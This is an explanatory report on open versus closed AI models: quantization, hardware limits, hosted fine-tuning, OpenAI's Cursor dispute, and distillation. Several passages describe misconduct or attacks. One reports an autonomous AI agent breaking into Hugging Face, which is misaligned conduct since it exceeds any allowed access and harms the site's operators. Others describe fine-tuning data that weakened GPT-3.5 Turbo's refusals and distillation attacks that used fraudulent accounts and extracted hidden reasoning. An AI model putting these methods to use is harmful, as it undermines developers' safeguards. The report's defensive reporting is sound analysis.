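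In llama.cpp's 8-bit format, each block of 32 weights has a 16-bit step size, which brings the total to 8.5 bits per weight. The common 4-bit format groups eight such blocks together. Each block has a 6-bit step size and a 6-bit offset, and two 16-bit numbers set the range of the step sizes and offsets for the whole group, for a total of 4.5 bits per weight. The 2-bit format has a similar arrangement with smaller blocks and uses 2.625 bits per weight.

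A single file usually mixes these formats, since some parts of a model tolerate rounding better than others. *Kimi K3 GGUF*, a community conversion, stores most of the model in the 2-bit format, other large blocks of weights in 4 bits, the output layer in 8, and a few small but sensitive parts in 32. It averages 2.67 bits per weight and takes up about 930 GB, or 60% of the original download. Users of llama.cpp can also run sample text through a model first to find which weights matter most and round those more carefully, but *Kimi K3 GGUF* was made without that step.

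GPTQ, a method from 2022, reduces the error in another way. It rounds weights in sequence and adjusts the ones it has not yet rounded to make up for the errors. In the example above, 4-bit rounding lowers −0.91 to −1.0, a change of 0.09. Suppose the next weight, 0.07, usually receives about the same input. GPTQ would raise it by 0.09 to 0.16, which rounds to 0.2 instead of 0. The two weights originally added up to −0.84. They add up to −1.0 after plain rounding and −0.8 after GPTQ. To find out which inputs tend to move together, GPTQ runs a small amount of sample text through each layer. The method has quantized a model with 175 billion parameters in about four hours on one GPU.

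### What quality is lost

The llama.cpp project measures the damage with perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts the next token, where lower is better. Its documentation gives these results for Llama 3 8B:

| Format | Size | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 16.1 GB | 6.23 |
| 8-bit | 8.5 GB | 6.23 |
| 4-bit, with some parts at higher precision | 4.9 GB | 6.41 |
| 2-bit, with some parts at higher precision | 3.2 GB | 9.75 |

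Going down to 8 bits raises perplexity by almost nothing, and going down to 4 bits raises it by about 3%. The 2-bit version is more than 50% worse, even though it averages about 3 bits. Someone with limited memory would often do better with a smaller model at 4 bits than with a larger one at 2.

Llama 3 dates from April 2024, and perplexity measures prediction one token at a time, so it may miss errors that build up when a model works on a task for hours. Developers have started to prepare their models for low precision. According to NVIDIA, Moonshot trained Kimi K3 with 4-bit weights from the supervised fine-tuning stage onward, so that the model learned to work despite the rounding. Moonshot released no 16-bit version, so the 4-bit file is the full-quality model.

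Thunder Compute, which also rents out GPUs, describes a more compressed, 1-bit version of Kimi K3 that still takes about 650 GB and falls short of the quality and speed a business would need. The company has a commercial interest in saying so, but its assessment fits the pattern for Llama 3.

Quantized models can still do serious work. After an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face in 2026, the company wanted to analyse the attacker's code. Safeguards on leading closed models blocked the request, so the company used a quantized copy of the open model GLM-5.2 on its own servers, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026).

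### Fine-tuning on one card

LoRA trains a small set of added weights but still needs the original weights in memory. QLoRA, a 2023 method, stores the original weights in 4 bits each. Its 4-bit values are closer together near zero, where most weights lie, so rounding changes typical weights less. During training, the computer converts each layer back to 16 bits just before using it and updates only the added weights. The added weights stay at 16 bits, so rounding does not erase small adjustments.

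For a model with 65 billion parameters, QLoRA cut the memory needed for fine-tuning from more than 780 GB to less than 48 GB. The larger figure corresponds to 12 bytes per weight: two for the weight, two for the direction in which training should change it, and eight for running averages that steady the changes. With QLoRA, the original weights take up 32.5 GB and need no extra storage because they never change. The researchers fine-tuned a model of this size in 24 hours on one professional graphics card and found that QLoRA matched 16-bit fine-tuning in their tests.

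QLoRA makes it cheap to specialise models with up to several tens of billions of parameters. Kimi K3 is still too large to specialise this way on a desktop, since its 4-bit weights alone take up 1.4 TB.

Quantized weights are a worse starting point when somebody wants to change all of them, as with Mistral's leaked miqu.

### Why memory bandwidth limits speed

A model can fit in memory and still be too slow. To produce each token, the processor has to read every weight it uses, so the number of tokens per second can't exceed the memory bandwidth (how much data the memory can deliver each second) divided by the size of those weights. A typical desktop's main memory delivers about 90 GB per second, and the RTX 5090's memory delivers about 1,800 GB. A 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits therefore produces at most about 2.6 tokens per second from the desktop's main memory, which is slower than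 most people read.

Mixture-of-experts models ease this limit. Such a model contains many groups of weights, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. msuiche, in *Local Models Within Reach*, gives the example of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which stores 35 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion per token. The upper limits on speed at 4 bits are:

| Model | Memory needed | Read per token | Desktop memory | RTX 5090 |
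|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 7B | 3.5 GB | 3.5 GB | 26 tokens/s | 510 tokens/s |
| Ordinary 35B | 17.5 GB | 17.5 GB | 5 tokens/s | 100 tokens/s |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 17.5 GB | 1.5 GB | 60 tokens/s | 1,200 tokens/s |

Real speeds are lower, especially at the top of this range, where calculation becomes the limit. But the design makes a 35-billion-parameter model usable on a machine without a good graphics card.

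Using only some of a model's experts for each token does not reduce the amount of memory needed. Kimi K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token, or about 104 billion parameters out of 2.8 trillion, but the next token may need a different 16, so all of them have to be ready. One Hugging Face user, in *Hosting 3T-Class MoEs (Kimi K3) on Recycled Hardware*, proposed running it on an old two-processor server with 16 channels of memory and a graphics card. Such a server reads about 410 GB per second, and Kimi K3 needs about 52 GB per token, which allows at most 8 tokens per second. That would be enough for one user willing to wait. Without the graphics card, long prompts would take much longer to process, because reading a prompt depends more on computing speed than on memory bandwidth.

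### How far consumer hardware lags

In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that a single RTX 5090 graphics card, then under $2,500, could run open models that matched the best models, open or closed, of 6 to 12 months earlier. It compared them on four measures, including the science benchmark GPQA-Diamond. LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B, from July 2025, scored 74%, about seven months after OpenAI's o1 scored 75%. Epoch AI cautioned that developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be somewhat longer.

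This estimate has not been updated. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. That figure covers models of any size, and the leading open models no longer fit on a gaming card, so the lag for consumer hardware could have grown while the lag for open models as a whole stayed short.

In a talk published by AI Engineer (2026), practitioner Ahmad Osman predicted that a single RTX 5090 would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 in about 18 months, in late 2027. He called this conservative. If he is right, gaming cards trail the largest open models by about a year and a half, and the best closed models by more. msuiche reports that a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 fits in a high-end laptop and handles the reasoning and tool use that he had struggled to get from a 7-billion-parameter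 model the summer before.

### What people download

Most downloads are of models far smaller than any of these. The largest study, *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), covers 851,000 models on Hugging Face and 2.2 billion downloads between June 2020 and August 2025. A few very large models raised the average size of a downloaded model from 827 million parameters in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025, but the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million, which is small enough to run on a phone.

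*Economies of Open Intelligence* attributes the low median to limited hardware. That is only part of the explanation, because many of these models aren't built for conversation. In 2025, about a third of downloads among popular models were for text encoders, which turn text into numbers for searching and sorting. A company that needs a search engine has no reason to download a trillion-parameter model, whatever hardware it owns.

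Automatic downloads also distort the figures. The study counted at most one download per user, model and day, and its main analysis excluded models more than a year old. Hugging Face's August 2026 report uses a less strict count, in which one small text encoder released years earlier accounts for 1.55 billion downloads in seven months. That is most of what the earlier study counted for all models over five years. Among models whose size is listed, those with fewer than 1 billion parameters make up 83% of all-time downloads and those above 100 billion about 1%, according to theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026* (2026). Neither count includes use through an API, so both understate how many people use large open models.

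The rise of quantization is better evidence that hardware holds people back. In the study's sample of popular models, quantized models grew from 1.1% of downloads in 2023 to 12.2% in 2025. Volunteers and small firms do most of the converting. The AI Wire reports that Alibaba's Qwen team published 54 of the 28,531 GGUF conversions of its models. Converting a model requires its weights, and people who download the converted version don't need to learn how to convert it.

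### Renting the hardware for the largest models

The weights and a good gaming card are enough to run a model of up to about 30 billion parameters, and the owner can keep using both without anyone's permission. A gaming card is not enough for Kimi K3. vLLM's *Kimi K3* (2026), the instructions for running the model with a widely used serving program, lists only data-centre chips as tested and recommends two servers if the chips are Nvidia's H200s. In *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, a user describes running the model on two such servers.

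If an H200 rents for $2 to $4 an hour, 16 of them cost $32 to $64 an hour, or roughly $280,000 to $560,000 for a year of nonstop use. A small company with $1 million could afford that, and far more easily if it needed the model only a few hours a day. A hobbyist could pay for an afternoon. Many users will not run the model themselves. Thunder Compute points out that Ollama, a popular program for running models at home, offers a version of Kimi K3 that sends the user's prompts to remote servers.

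So for the largest open models, most people now depend on whoever owns the chips instead of on the developer. This dependence is weaker, since several companies rent out suitable machines and a customer can move the same weights between them. Moonshot could not stop people from running its model by withdrawing it, but a chip shortage, higher rental prices or a rule against renting to them could.

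## Which improvements need the weights and which work through an API

A company that uses a closed model through an API doesn't need a server full of H200s, because the developer runs the model. But the company can make only the improvements that the developer permits. Many cheap improvements work through an API because they change the model's input or process its answers without changing its weights.

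The table lists the minimum access each enhancement needs. It introduces two terms. A loss function is the formula that measures a model's errors during training, which determines the direction in which training adjusts the weights. Activations are the intermediate numbers a model calculates while producing an answer.

| Enhancement | Least access needed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting, including worked examples | Plain API | Only the input text changes |
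| Retrieval | Plain API | The user's software finds relevant passages and adds them to the prompt |
| Tools, such as a calculator or browser | Plain API | The model writes a request, and the user's software runs the tool and returns the result |
| Scaffolds that chain calls | Plain API | The program that chooses the next step runs on the user's computer |
| Sampling many answers and choosing one | Plain API | The user pays for extra answers and ranks them with a separate checker |
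| Supervised fine-tuning on a modest dataset | Hosted fine-tuning | The weights have to change, but the developer can change them using the customer's examples |
| RL with the customer's own grader | Hosted fine-tuning | The customer's grader scores the answers, and the developer updates the weights |
| Fine-tuning with one's own loss function or a very large dataset | Weights | Developers' services offer a fixed set of methods and cap the data |
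| Continued pretraining | Weights | Training updates most or all of the weights, on more text than those services accept |
| Merging | Weights | The calculation combines the weights or layers of two models |
| Quantization | Weights | The procedure rewrites the stored numbers |
| Editing or steering activations | Weights | The user has to read and change numbers inside the model while it runs |

The enhancements at the top of the table tend to make each use of a model more expensive, as in the examples from Davidson and colleagues, while fine-tuned models such as Toolformer cost no more to use than they did before fine-tuning.

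Suppose a normal answer costs one cent and a scaffold raises that to 80 cents. After about 127,000 answers, the extra spending passes $100,000, roughly the compute cost of a Toolformer-style fine-tuning run on a $100 million base model. A law firm with a few hundred questions a month would do better with the scaffold. A company that answers a million customer emails a year would save money by fine-tuning, if the fine-tuned model works as well.

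### How researchers use open and closed models

Published research gives some idea of which improvements people make when they have the weights. Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), studied eight families of open models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3, in *The Use of Open Models in Research*. For each family, they reviewed up to 100 of the most-cited papers that named it in the title or abstract. Of roughly 550 papers, 258 used a model in a way that required its weights. They also reviewed about 200 papers on closed models, 137 of which had used one.

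They sorted what the researchers did into eight kinds of use:

| Kind of use | Share of the 258 open-model papers | Needs the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Not counted | No |
| Fine-tuning | 67% | Mostly |
| Examination (studying a model's internals) | 27% | Mostly |
| Compression (quantization and other ways of shrinking a model) | 27% | Yes |
| Modification (other changes, such as a longer context window) | 16% | Yes |
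| Continued pretraining | 8% | Yes |
| Combination (merging models, or joining a language model to an image model) | 8% | Yes |
| Hardware benchmarking (testing how a model runs on particular chips) | 1% | Yes |

Many papers involved several of these things, so the shares add up to more than 100%. Five of the eight kinds need the weights, two mostly do, and one does not. Researchers did almost nothing but prompt the closed models. None of the papers on GPT-4 and Claude 3 involved fine-tuning those models, so Miller and colleagues searched separately and found eight papers in which researchers had fine-tuned older OpenAI models through the API.

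The shares don't measure how often researchers need weights, because the study left out papers that only prompted an open model. The count of five in eight also overstates how much API users lose, because compression and hardware benchmarking mainly help people run a model on their own machines, which API users don't have to do. The uses that make a model better at a task are mostly fine-tuning, continued pretraining, combination and some of the modifications, and fine-tuning is by far the most common. So the main thing API users lose is full control over fine-tuning.

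The study covers papers published up to 2024, and universities took part in 87% of the open-model papers. Companies that customise models for their own products seldom publish how they do it, so their needs may differ from those the study covers.

Which improvements need the weights also depends on what developers choose to offer through an API. Miller and colleagues counted fine-tuning as requiring weights when OpenAI's hosted service could not do the same job. At the time, that service did not offer direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers where one is marked as better. OpenAI later added DPO, but the study still counts it among the uses of open models. Developers could in principle let outsiders do much more through an API, but Miller and colleagues expect them to hold back because wider access could expose their methods to competitors.

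### Fine-tuned open models against closed ones

Models available only through an API are usually stronger than open-weight models, but access to the weights allows more kinds of improvement. Anything that works through a plain API, such as a good scaffold or retrieval system, also works on an open model. Which option performs better therefore depends on whether the closed model's lead is larger than the extra gain from fine-tuning.

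Suppose a closed model's lead over an open model is equivalent to three times more pretraining compute, and fine-tuning the open model on chemistry data is equivalent to five times more on chemistry questions. The open model would then be better at chemistry and worse at everything else. This assumes that scaffolds help both models equally, which may overestimate the open model's relative performance if stronger models make better use of tools.

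Miller and colleagues describe three cases in which the open model did well on its chosen subject:

- Researchers at Ohio State University built a chemistry dataset and fine-tuned several open models on it. The best of them beat GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on many chemistry tasks.
- Another group merged a general model with a specialised biology model and added supervised fine-tuning. The result was about as good as GPT-3.5 Turbo on popular medical benchmarks.
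- Meta continued pretraining Llama 2 on long documents and changed how it keeps track of word order. The new version beat a long-context version of GPT-3.5 Turbo overall on a set of long-document tasks.

In the first two cases, specialised data made the difference, and outsiders could freely tune the models on it because they had the weights. But all three closed models are long out of date, and the people who ran the tests had built one of the competing models. It is also unclear how the closed models would have done with a careful scaffold, a chemistry database to search and many attempts per question. The results show that tuning can overcome a closed model's lead on a narrow subject, but not how long the advantage lasts once the closed developer releases a better model.

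Using Llama 2, NVIDIA researchers compared a longer context window, which required modifying the model, with retrieval, which an API user could have added. Retrieval improved both the short-context and long-context versions, and combining the two enhancements worked best. For work with documents, an API customer could therefore get only part of the gain available to someone with the weights. Developers have since lengthened the context windows of their closed models, so API customers now get much of the benefit of longer context too.

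### What a hosted fine-tuning service controls

Miller and colleagues used OpenAI's service as their yardstick for hosted fine-tuning because it was more customisable than others. In June 2025 a customer of that service could:

- choose one of eight closed models, most of them variants of GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-4o;
- upload up to 512 MB of training data, or ask for a higher limit;
- choose supervised fine-tuning, DPO or reinforcement fine-tuning;
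- set the number of passes through the data, the number of examples per update and the size of each update;
- watch three statistics that track how training is going.

The customer could not write a new loss function, see which weights had changed or examine the model's internals. OpenAI also kept the trained weights on its own servers.

The 512 MB data limit is large enough for fine-tuning on small datasets but not for continued pretraining. At roughly four characters per token, it holds about 130 million tokens. LIMO's 817 examples would fit easily, and one group in the CSET study uploaded Alpaca's 52,000 examples to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, the extra mathematical text that made a small model respond better to RL came to about 10 billion tokens, or around 40 GB, which is nearly 80 times the limit.

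Reinforcement fine-tuning requires more from the customer, who supplies a set of prompts and a grader. According to OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the company's system then runs the RL, from sampling answers to updating the model.

This arrangement helps small firms because OpenAI handles the coordination of many computers while the weights are changing, which Beren listed as one of the hardest parts of RL. The customer still has to write a grader that the model can't cheat, and has less information for working out what went wrong if training fails.

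Two groups of researchers ran into these limits with GPT-3.5. One fine-tuned it to do better on the American bar exam and wrote that OpenAI's documentation and software restricted how well they could interpret the effect of their settings. The other taught it to plan the movements of self-driving cars but could not measure how long it took to respond, so they could not say whether it was fast enough for real traffic.

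A developer also takes on some risk by offering the service. In the study that used Alpaca's data, a handful of deliberately harmful examples made GPT-3.5 Turbo less likely to refuse dangerous requests, and so did the ordinary Alpaca examples. A developer can check the uploaded data for harmful examples, but harmless-looking data that has the same effect is harder to screen out.

### OpenAI's withdrawal from fine-tuning

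New customers can no longer use the service. OpenAI is winding down the platform, as OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* announces, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* sets out three dates:

- 7 May 2026: organisations that had never run fine-tuning on the platform could no longer start.
- 2 July 2026: organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days could no longer train new ones.
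- 6 January 2027: the remaining customers lose the ability to train new models.

Customers can keep using the models they have trained until OpenAI retires the underlying base model. For some of these models, the scheduled retirement date has passed. Reinforcement fine-tuning worked only with o4-mini, and OpenAI scheduled both o4-mini and its fine-tuned versions for shutdown on 23 October 2026. Supervised fine-tuning covered three versions of GPT-4.1, and fine-tuned copies of the smallest had the same shutdown date. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini both date from April 2025, and customers of the self-serve platform could not use either method on the newer GPT-5 models.

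OpenAI recommends replacements from its newer families, such as GPT-5.6 Terra for fine-tuned o4-mini, but the customer's training does not carry over. A customer who spent months collecting examples and tuning a grader can reuse the examples as test questions or put a few into the prompt, but loses the trained model. Some customers will lose little, because a newer model with a good prompt may beat an older one with fine-tuning. Others wanted a fixed style, a lower price or a rare skill, which a stronger general model may not provide.

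Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud, has kept some fine-tuning going for longer. In February, it announced on its Foundry blog that existing customers, but not new ones, could continue to train the summer 2024 versions of two models (davevoutila, 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*). Hundreds of customers had run trillions of tokens through fine-tuned versions, which is heavy use by a small number of firms.

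A small group that starts today therefore can't use supervised fine-tuning on OpenAI's self-serve platform, which moves the method from the middle of the access table to the bottom. The group can prompt and scaffold OpenAI's latest models, or it can fine-tune an open model.

### Hosted training on open models

Fine-tuning an open model used to require renting suitable chips and learning how to run training across them. Several companies now sell services in which they host the training and the customer designs it. Thinking Machines launched one such service, Tinker, in October 2025. The customer writes the training program on an ordinary computer, and the program sends instructions to the company's machines, which hold the open model and do the heavy calculation.

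Snowflake, which stores and analyses business data, describes a similar service in *Cortex Training*. Customers can run supervised fine-tuning or RL, and choose between LoRA and updating all the weights. They can also write their own training loop, the program that picks examples, measures errors and triggers updates to the model. Snowflake manages the chips, schedules the work and saves progress. Together AI's *Together Post-Training* divides the work in the same way for Qwen, GLM and Kimi models, and promises customers that they will own the result.

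| | OpenAI's fine-tuning service | Hosted training on open models | Own or rented machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | A few closed models from 2025 or earlier | Open models that the host supports | Any open model |
| Training method | A short menu | The customer can write the training loop | Anything |
| Trained model | Stays with OpenAI | Belongs to the customer, at Together AI | Belongs to the customer |
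| Who manages the chips | OpenAI | The host | The customer |

These hosts can offer so much control because the base weights are public, so they have no secret model to protect. LoRA also keeps the price down because it leaves the original weights fixed, which lets a host keep one copy of a large model in memory while many customers train their own small sets of added weights on it. Sharing a copy matters for a model like Kimi K3, which fills a whole server before training begins.

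Snowflake claims, based on its own benchmarks, that its service costs up to 61% less than similar competing services. That figure doesn't include preparing data and graders, which is the largest expense for many customers. Customers also still need somebody who can write a training loop. Hosting removes much of the hardware problem and part of the engineering, but the skills that Lambert and Beren describe remain scarce.

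With hosted training, a small group can train a model without storing its weights or having a computer able to run it, as long as the developer has published the weights and at least one host will accept the group as a customer. If a host turns the group away, another company can load the same base model, and the group can bring its trained weights if it has downloaded them. A group that depends on a closed model can get it only from the developer or from a partner, such as Microsoft, that sells it under the developer's terms.

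### OpenAI's plan to cut off Cursor

Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Release* that a developer can block an API user at any time. Large companies face this risk too. The coding tool Cursor had offered OpenAI's models for nearly four years when Elon Musk's company SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to end the contract and proposed a shutoff date of 12 November.

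OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) gave as the reason that OpenAI could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service. It said that Twitter had broken its contract after Musk bought the company, and that Musk had admitted under oath that his AI company xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. Both businesses are now part of SpaceX. OpenAI's contract with Cursor gave it a limited period in which to cancel after a change of owner. OpenAI said it was giving the longest notice the contract provided, 76 days, and would not supply future models to Cursor in the meantime.

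OpenAI did not go through with the cutoff. On 12 November it extended Cursor's access without giving an end date, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). SpaceX renamed the product Grok Build at the end of the month. On 2 December the two companies announced an agreement that keeps OpenAI's models in the tool and adds the GPT-6 family, including Astra, OpenAI's most capable line. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the agreement includes stronger protections on how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs, which matter because a competitor can train its own models on the outputs. Neither company disclosed the financial terms.

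Programmers lost less than the August announcement suggested. The existing models stayed available throughout, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*, adds that programmers could have kept using OpenAI's models in Cursor with their own API keys, at standard prices. Cursor also offered models from Anthropic and Google and some open-weight ones, and had trained models of its own. But OpenAI had said it would give Cursor no new models, and the two companies took three months to agree on terms that changed this.

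The case suggests that the developer has the advantage in such a dispute. OpenAI could change what Cursor could sell by giving notice, and SpaceX got the newest models only by accepting stricter terms. A start-up built on a single closed model would have less to bargain with than a company worth $60 billion. If it had built on an open model, it could lose future versions and support in a dispute with the developer, but the model it was already using would keep working. The case is weak evidence that developers often cut customers off, since OpenAI had an unusual grievance and then settled.

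## Whether a model's outputs can replace its weights

The agreement that kept OpenAI's models in Grok Build limits how SpaceX may use their outputs. A competitor could use such outputs for distillation, which transfers some of a strong model's ability (the teacher) to another model (the student) and requires only API access to the teacher. If distillation transferred enough of that ability, keeping the teacher's weights private would protect very little.

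### What a student can learn from answers

The word originally had a narrower meaning. In 2015 Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described a method in which the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", and the teacher gives "Canberra" 0.90, "Sydney" 0.08 and "Melbourne" 0.02. With p for the teacher's probabilities and q for the student's, strict distillation adjusts the student to minimise

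−Σ p(x) log q(x)

summed over all tokens x. The sum is lowest when the two sets of probabilities are equal, so a single word also teaches the student that Sydney is a likelier mistake than Melbourne.

Someone using an ordinary API sees only "Canberra". They can train the student to predict that word, but it carries no information about the alternatives. The student still picks up the teacher's habits over millions of answers, though it needs much more text. Some APIs report probabilities, but only for a few of the most likely tokens. Lambert points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that strict distillation is therefore impossible through an API. The term is now used loosely to mean training on a stronger model's answers.

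| What the trainer can see | Through a closed model's API | With the teacher's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Yes | Yes |
| The full reasoning behind them | Usually hidden or summarised | Yes |
| The probability of every possible next token | No | Yes |

The hidden reasoning matters most in practice. According to Lambert, answers without it are very hard to train on.

Both kinds of distillation require a student model that the trainer can train. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1. Meta pretrained its smaller LLaMA models on about a trillion tokens, 250 times as many, so 4 billion could not produce a good model from scratch. They are enough only for a student that already has broad knowledge, such as the Qwen2.5 models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs. Even among these, the smallest students did far worse on hard maths.

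At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, 4 billion tokens would cost $40,000. A small group could afford that, but not the cost of pretraining a strong student. The teacher's outputs can replace part of what its weights would give the group, but the group still needs someone else to supply the student's weights.

### The allegations of February 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of training on Claude's outputs on an industrial scale. The company said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges, violating its terms of service and regional restrictions.

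| Company | Exchanges | Main abilities targeted | Tokens, at 10,000 to 25,000 per exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers for RL, rewriting politically sensitive replies | 1.5 to 3.8 billion |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Agents, tool use, coding, computer vision | 34 to 85 billion |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding agents, tool use | 130 to 325 billion |

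The last column applies Lambert's guess about the length of an exchange to each company. He estimated 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax combined. Epoch AI suggests that MiniMax may have been able to collect 100 billion, which implies fewer than 8,000 tokens per exchange. Both estimates are well above the 20 billion tokens that Lambert's own team used to fine-tune its Olmo 3 model, though he thinks ten times as many would have been reasonable.

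Lambert considered DeepSeek's share negligible for its next flagship model and probably the work of a small team. At the rate he used, though, that share comes close to the 4 billion tokens that would be enough to distil R1. That many tokens could matter for a small specialised model if every exchange were a worked solution, but many were not.

Outsiders cannot check the allegations. Anthropic says it traced the accounts to the companies with high confidence, mainly from data about the requests. It also used the announcement to argue for export controls on chips. The announcement includes no reply from the three companies. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that several leading Chinese laboratories dispute the wider claim that distillation explains their progress. China's Commerce Ministry said in July that American accusations of this kind had no basis in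 fact or law, and that American companies distil from Chinese models too, according to unwire.hk's *美國 AI 加強反蒸餾* (2026).

In a September report, Anthropic also accused DeepSeek and Moonshot of sending their users' sensitive data to Claude. China's internet regulator is investigating both companies over this, according to The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*. This suggests that the regulator did not dismiss the claim, but the investigation concerns users' data, not distillation.

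### How much compute outputs can save

In the Epoch AI essay, Anson Ho estimates how much pretraining compute a developer can avoid by training on a stronger model's outputs. The R1 distillations suggest a saving of several times on GPQA and of several orders of magnitude on MATH. Ho distrusts results that vary this much between two tests, so he looks for broader evidence:

- Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the tokens. Its recipe combined distillation with other improvements, so distillation alone probably saved less than that.
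- OpenAI's mini models, which it distils from larger ones, plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the originals. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini in only about 56% of comparisons, although the mini models do much worse on some benchmarks.

He tentatively concludes that distillation can cut compute several-fold across a broad range of abilities, but he doubts that a tenfold cut is possible. A company with a tenth of its rival's compute would still be 2.5 times behind after a fourfold saving. The same saving hardly matters to a group with $1 million, because a leading model costs hundreds of times that much.

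Ho attaches four caveats to the estimate. A student a hundred times smaller than its teacher probably can't match its range of abilities. Developers may tune distilled models to particular benchmarks, and OpenAI's mini models are often weak at recalling facts. Leading companies can keep their best models to themselves or sell them only to chosen customers. And a model that reasons well in many settings usually needs large-scale RL of its own.

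Lambert and Beren put more emphasis on the need for RL than Ho does, and both have argued that outputs mainly help a model get started. A stronger model's solution is of little use in RL because it contains steps the student would rarely take, so scoring it gives little information about how the student should change. The student also has to generate its own attempts, which takes most of the compute in RL, so a rival's API can't save a developer much of that compute.

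They also think the start is replaceable. Beren compares distillation to American laboratories paying human experts, through companies such as Scale and Mercor, to write out solutions. He thinks Chinese developers copy from models, as his own company Zyphra does, because it is much cheaper, and that they could hire Chinese experts if they had to. That might take a while to arrange. A social media user quoted by unwire.hk claimed that many Chinese mathematics PhDs sell their work to American data companies, which pay better.

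Lambert does see a large benefit from distillation when a developer moves into a field where its model is weak. For example, American labs are far ahead on the physics benchmark CritPt, and a set of answers from a leading model could help another developer start training in that area. Overall, he expects distillation from closed models to matter less as RL takes up more of post-training.

Some newer methods combine features of distillation and RL. In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer and the teacher supplies its probability for each token, so the student gets detailed corrections to its own attempt. Developers use this to combine several specialist models into one. Because it is a form of strict distillation, the developer must be able to read the teacher's probabilities, which in practice limits the teachers to its own models or open-weight ones.

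Ho and Lambert hold fairly similar views. Lambert calls distillation "a shortcut to more compute", especially for Chinese companies that have money but can't buy enough chips. He differs from Ho mainly in how much of the final model's ability he attributes to the teacher. That share depends on whether a model that starts out better is still better after a lot of RL.

### What followed the defences

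Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on 12 October, cites early evidence that new methods cut the data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99%. The defences mainly protect Claude's reasoning. Anthropic also banned tens of thousands of accounts and says its safeguards wrongly block fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Anthropic accused Zhipu of distilling from Claude while developing GLM-5.3. Zhipu did not immediately respond to Reuters.

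OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November, describes similar measures. In the company's internal tests, attempts to extract the model's reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. Both companies measured their own defences, and Anthropic's estimate may leave out distillers the company never spotted.

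OpenAI also compared models fine-tuned on a teacher's exact reasoning with models fine-tuned on summaries of it. The first group generally did better on cybersecurity benchmarks. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that the advantage persisted after further RL when the models could use more compute per question. This is evidence that the starting data still matters after RL. But the study covers one field, and OpenAI was making the case for hiding its models' reasoning. Both groups also learned from the teacher in some form, so the study doesn't show how a student without a teacher would have done.

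In late November, Chinese developers began to describe a slowdown. The South Korean broadcaster SBS relayed interviews by The Information in *우리는 끝났다"…미국의 칩·토큰 차단에 중국 AI 개발 정체*. One source said that people inside DeepSeek had estimated that if distillation from American models became completely impossible, the gap between DeepSeek and the best American models would grow from between three and six months to nine months.

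If a year of progress at the frontier is worth a tenfold increase in compute, counting both better methods and larger training runs, then the estimated further delay of three to six months is equivalent to having 1.8 to 3.2 times less compute. This is at or just below the low end of what Ho means by several-fold, and far from tenfold. If frontier progress were slower, the equivalent would be smaller.

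DeepSeek's estimate is partly consistent with what Lambert and Beren argue, since it predicts a delay of months rather than a halt. But by that estimate the lag would become 1.5 to 3 times as long, which is hard to reconcile with Beren's view that losing access would not hamper Chinese developers much. A researcher quoted by unwire.hk said that data a team could once collect in one attempt might now take ten. Another person in the industry thought the defences might hurt Chinese developers more than the chip restrictions did.

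The slowdown is a poor test because American chip rules tightened at the same time. On 16 November the US Commerce Department announced that overseas data centres would need a licence to rent large amounts of advanced computing to Chinese companies. Moonshot had already withdrawn from a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia, according to SBS. Zhipu reportedly delayed releases because it had lost access to chips. Tom's Hardware attributes the possible nine-month gap to both causes, while the DeepSeek estimate covered only distillation.

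The benchmark scores don't settle the question either. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading Chinese model, scored 47. But a recent change in the index's method had slightly lowered Chinese models' scores, and the American models had also improved. A model released in November would have finished much of its training before the October defences could affect it.

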